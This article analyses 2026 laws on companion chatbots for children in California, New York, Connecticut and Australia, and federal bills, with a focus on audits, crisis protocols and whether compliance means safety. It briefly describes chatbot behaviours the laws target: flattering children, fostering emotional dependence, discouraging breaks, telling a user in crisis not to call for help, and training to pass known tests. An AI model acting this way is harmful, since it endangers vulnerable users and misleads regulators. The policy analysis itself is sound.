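The assessment covers physical and financial harm, serious intrusions on privacy, unlawful discrimination, and "severe" psychological harm to "a reasonable child". The last category could exclude some harms that matter for companion chatbots, because a child who gradually sees less of their friends may not suffer severe harm, and the children at greatest risk may react differently from a reasonable child.

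### Adam's Law: defaults and forbidden behaviour

A child's account must start with four settings:

- The chatbot does not use earlier conversations in new ones.
- Push notifications are off.
- A single session lasts no more than one hour.
- Total chat time is no more than two hours a day across all of the company's companion chatbots.

Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, and parents can also block access entirely for children under 16. If no parent has linked an account, the limits stay in place. In ChatGPT, by contrast, quiet hours apply only if a parent sets them up. California's approach is better for children whose parents are not involved, because they get the strictest limits automatically.

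The law does not define how long a break must last before a new session begins, so the daily cap may matter more than the hourly one. A child who reaches the cap can still open another company's app.

The memory rule has a useful exception for information a company needs to keep the child safe, such as a note that the child has mentioned suicide. Users aged 16 and 17 can also return to stored conversations, as long as the company doesn't use those conversations to build a lasting profile.

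Companies must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour towards children. Some concern content, such as encouraging self-harm or taking part in obscene material. Many others concern attachment:

- expressing romantic interest
- claiming to have emotions or a special understanding of the child
- discouraging breaks
- praising the child excessively
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
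- asking for purchases to maintain the relationship

California requires much more than filters, but taking "reasonable measures" does not guarantee results. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT's replies on feelings and dependence mostly stayed the same after OpenAI adopted similar rules.

The three-hour break reminder for minors is being repealed, which makes sense once sessions stop after an hour. Adam's Law requires usage reminders and periodic notices that the chatbot is an AI, without setting an interval. These replacements start in July 2027, but the repeal has no delayed date. For the first six months of 2027, California's companion chatbot laws will apparently require neither the break reminder nor SB 243's measures against sexually explicit material for minors. Companies can keep these features voluntarily, and other states' laws may give them a reason to.

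### Adam's Law: crises and audits

The crisis protocol for children must provide a clear referral within the service. If the company determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, notify a linked parent (unless this risks serious harm to the child), or do both.

If the company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. The same record-keeping duty applies after it warns a parent of a threat. These records could settle some disputes over selective evidence in cases such as Raine's.

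The law also requires an independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch for products launched after that date, and then every two years. The auditor must report whether the company set up the required policies and followed them, and describe any testing of whether its safeguards work. A separate bill, AB 1405, determines which of two versions of the audit rules applies, but these duties are the same in both.

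The public will see only a high-level summary. The attorney general gets a fuller summary and can request the report for cause, but must keep it confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have required the attorney general to publish an annual report on the audits, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The final law dropped this requirement.

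Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit until 2032. Character.AI would earn about $64 million a year if every month matched its best. At the rate Sensor Tower reported for the first quarter of 2026, all companion apps together would earn about $600 million a year. The audits will therefore apply mainly to large technology companies, while the specialised companion apps, which did worst in independent tests, will probably be exempt for years.

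Small companies still have to follow the other rules. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children and their parents can sue over actual harm, although emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

By January 2028, companies must also test with children and parents whether these users can find and use the safety features. A company could pass by showing that parents can find the time limit, without measuring whether the limit improves anyone's sleep.

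### New York's banned features

New York went beyond requiring disclosure on 28 October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bans a dozen "unsafe" features for under-18s from 1 January 2027. Penalties can include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that fines can reach $25,000 per violation and that the attorney general will run a complaints website.

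The version of New York's bill that passed prohibits chatbots from flattering minors, offering them personal opinions or implying a relationship with them, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. California, by contrast, mostly requires a process for managing such behaviour. New York's rules are simpler to state, but Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that their broad wording raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

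Some of these prohibitions could weaken crisis protocols. An earlier version of the bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), barred chatbots from using information about a minor's health or personal life from a previous session or from more than 12 hours before. The rule had no exception for safety, so a chatbot that followed it could miss warning signs spread over several conversations. The signed wording may differ, but Hochul said chatbots would no longer be allowed to keep sensitive information about minors' physical and mental health.

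The same draft banned unprompted questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. A cautious company might then stop its chatbot from asking how a teenager is feeling when they only hint at a crisis. The draft authorised the attorney general to write detailed rules, which will partly determine whether this happens.

### What a chatbot is capable of

Connecticut's law, which Governor Ned Lamont signed on 2 June 2026, prohibits offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. These include offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) notes that Connecticut's list of harmful interactions is broader than those in the other state laws it compares. *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* (Metaverse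 Law, 2026) gives the law's starting date as 1 October 2026, while Tobey and colleagues give 2027.

Nobody can prove by testing that a language model is incapable of a harmful reply. If a chatbot fails in a share *p* of conversations, its chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A chatbot that fails once in 1,000 conversations has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. If teenagers had a million similar conversations with it, it would fail in about 1,000 of them. Even the safest model in the CompanionSafe tests failed some of the time, but the simulated users were pushing it to fail.

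Taken literally, Connecticut's standard could rule out almost any open-ended companion for minors. The words "reasonably foreseeable" may make it less strict, because a court could excuse a rare and unexpected failure. But they also discourage thorough testing, because a company can no longer call a failure unforeseeable once its tests have found it. Regulators could reduce this disincentive by requiring every company to run the same tests.

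California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in 2025, arguing that the state should protect children in a way that "does not effectively ban the use of the technology altogether", according to a California Legislature analysis. He promised to work on a new bill in 2026.

### The GUARD Act and other federal bills

The GUARD Act, sponsored by Senator Josh Hawley, would ban AI companions for minors nationwide. It would also require a chatbot to tell users of every age that it is not human and has no professional credentials. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

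The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, but the full Senate does not appear to have voted on it. Civil liberties groups call its language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

In June, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which would set national requirements for safety, privacy and parental controls, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). In August, a Senate committee approved four bills on children's online safety, some of which cover chatbots. These bills conflict with a package the House had already passed, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

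Under a law that bans minors from using companion chatbots, regulators would mainly check whether companies correctly identify which users are minors. The number of accounts a company closed would show that it was enforcing the ban, but not whether those children stopped using companions or moved to an app that doesn't comply with the law, a question central to the dispute over bans.

### What the twelve states have in common

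Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026. New York, California and Hawaii already had laws in force, and the other nine were Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. California and New York have each added another law this autumn, bringing the total to at least 14. More may follow, since legislators introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

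All 12 states require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to maintain a crisis protocol. Tobey and colleagues found that 10 of them also had protections for minors. New York has since passed a law that adds these protections, so Rhode Island is now the only one of the 12 without them.

The details vary, as Tobey and colleagues and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) show.

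| Requirement | States |
|---|---|
| Reminder every three hours for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Reminder every three hours for minors only | California (until 2027), Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Reminder every three hours for adults and every hour for minors | Connecticut, Washington |
| Crisis protocol also covers violence towards others | Connecticut, Rhode Island |
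| Crisis protocol also covers eating disorders | Georgia, Washington |
| Extra steps for repeated or severe signs of crisis | Colorado, Georgia, Oregon |

Oregon's crisis rule is the most promising. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, the company must intervene further, using clinical best practices. Most states only require companies to refer such users to help. Oregon's rule addresses the failure alleged in the Raine case, in which ChatGPT repeated its referrals many times.

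States also disagree about which products to cover. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover publicly available services that mainly simulate human conversation, even if the company did not design them for relationships (Eichen, *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*). California covers systems that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship, and Eichen and Leong expect this definition to include some general assistants. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have tried to shape state rules so that some of their main products are exempt. Since many teenagers confide in general assistants, such exemptions could exclude much of the use that the laws are meant to make safer.

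### Australia's compulsory questions

Australia's eSafety Commissioner can require companies to explain how they protect users. On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent notices to Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI about their practices over the previous quarter. The answers revealed a lack of robust age checks, gaps in filtering and few safety staff. Character.AI had 37 trust and safety staff, including moderators, and Chai had 6.5. Chub AI and Nomi had no dedicated trust and safety staff, and Nomi had only seven employees in total.

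The companies also reported how many complaints from users and others they had confirmed as breaches of their rules. For self-harm, Character.AI confirmed 642, Chai 28 and Nomi 2. Chub AI had no figure because its rules did not mention self-harm. Companies with stricter rules and better reporting tools will tend to report more breaches, so a regulator that ranked products by these numbers could reward the least careful company.

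Asking for error rates was more useful in principle, but none of the companies gave eSafety a usable set. Nomi had stopped recording them for some tools. Character.AI said it measured precision and recall but that its methods did not translate into an error rate. A regulator could ask for precision and recall, along with the sample of messages used to calculate them. eSafety says it does not comment in its report on how effective the tools were.

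The process coincided with changes to the products. Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, when eSafety was already talking to companies about what it expected of them. Character.AI introduced age checks for Australians in early 2026 and ended chat for those under 18. Chai said that, as of 8 March 2026, it no longer offered free access in Australia.

Most of eSafety's Age-Restricted Material Codes took effect the following day. They require eight parts of the online industry to prevent children from being exposed to pornography, high-impact violence, and material on self-harm, suicide or disordered eating. App stores had until 9 September to assess their risks and work out their duties, which include age checks for apps rated 18 and over. The timing suggests the codes influenced Chai, but the notices and bad publicity may have too.

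These categories mostly concern content, so a companion that acts jealous whenever a child mentions a friend, but never says anything sexual or violent, could fall outside them. In eSafety's 2026 survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, 8% had ever used an AI companion, equivalent to about 200,000 children nationally. Repeating the survey could show whether fewer children use companions after the codes, but measuring harm would also require questions about sleep, friendships and distress.

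### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also compel companies to provide information. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they measure and monitor their chatbots' negative effects, particularly on children. It also asked how they make money from engagement and how they enforce age limits.

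The FTC's inquiry is a study, not a lawsuit, and the agency has no deadline for publishing a report. Its comparable study of social media and video companies began in December 2020 and ended with a report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029, and by then most of the products it describes would probably have changed.

The FTC's questions could still produce evidence that state laws do not, including any unpublished surveys or experiments that companies have on loneliness or dependence. Because the orders went to several rivals, the FTC could also ask whether users who left one product appeared on another. But the seven companies do not include the makers of smaller apps such as Replika or Chai, where some of those users may have gone.

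### Can a company comply and still be unsafe?

Zavaleta-Monestel, Arguedas-Chacón and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Is Not Safety*, argue that laws such as SB 243 wrongly equate having a protocol with keeping users safe. They warn of "safety theatre", in which visible safeguards replace evidence that a chatbot behaves safely in a crisis. They compare companion chatbots with children's medicines, which regulators do not approve just because the manufacturer has written a safety policy.

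Their article is an editorial that relies mainly on a study by Brewster and colleagues, who tested chatbots before SB 243 took effect, so it can't show how well chatbots perform under the law. But the argument holds, because a company could satisfy much of SB 243 by displaying a crisis panel, even if the character then tells the user not to call.

One reply is that audits can check behaviour. Adam's Law, which California passed about six months after the editorial, meets some of its demands.

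| What Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues want | What Adam's Law requires |
|---|---|
| Independent tests using standard crisis scenarios | An independent audit, but no standard scenarios |
| A failure rate that counts as unsafe | No such threshold |
| Public results | A high-level summary |
| Retesting after major updates | A new risk assessment, and a new audit if it shows a higher risk to children |

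The rule on updates has a weakness because the company itself carries out the risk assessment that determines whether it needs an early audit. If it underestimates the effect of a new model, the next audit may not happen for another two years.

Regulators keep monitoring medicines and medical devices after approval, which is how Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues answer the objection companies might raise that they update their models too often for constant outside testing. Automated tests also make chatbots easier to recheck than drugs. MIRROR-Eval ran 960 simulated crisis conversations, and a regulator could repeat a similar set after each major update. The regulator would need to keep some scenarios secret so that companies could not train their models to pass.

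Even such a test would measure only what the chatbot says. To assess harm, a regulator would also need data on outcomes, such as surveys of a random sample of users, including people who have stopped using the app. Companies could pay for these surveys while an independent body chose the questions and held the answers. That would be expensive for a company with seven employees, so shared surveys funded by a small levy on the whole industry might work better than a separate study of each app.

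### What each report would reveal

| Reporting duty | What it reveals | Would it show a change in harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Published crisis protocol (SB 243) | That the company has a protocol | No |
| Annual count of referrals (SB 243) | How often a notice appeared | No, because the count depends mainly on the detector and the number of users |
| Risk assessment (Adam's Law) | How the chatbot did in tests before release | No, but it could show a change in replies |
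| Independent audit (Adam's Law) | Whether the company followed its policies and tested its safeguards | Only if those tests measured outcomes |
| Complaints to an attorney general (California, New York) | Failures that people noticed | Not reliably, because publicity also affects the number |
| Answers to eSafety's notices | Tools, staff and confirmed breaches | No |
| Answers to the FTC | Whatever the companies have measured | Possibly, if they have tracked users' well-being |

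Complaints and audits are still useful. A dozen similar complaints in a week could reveal a dangerous update long before a survey would, and an auditor may find that nobody reads the alerts.

Differences between state laws could provide better evidence than any of these reports. New York's ban on unsafe features starts in January 2027 and California's design duties start in July, while some states will have neither. Researchers could survey teenagers in all three groups of states before and after each date and compare the changes. They would need to start this month to get a baseline for New York. The comparison would fail if companies applied the strictest state's rules nationwide, although that might protect more children sooner.
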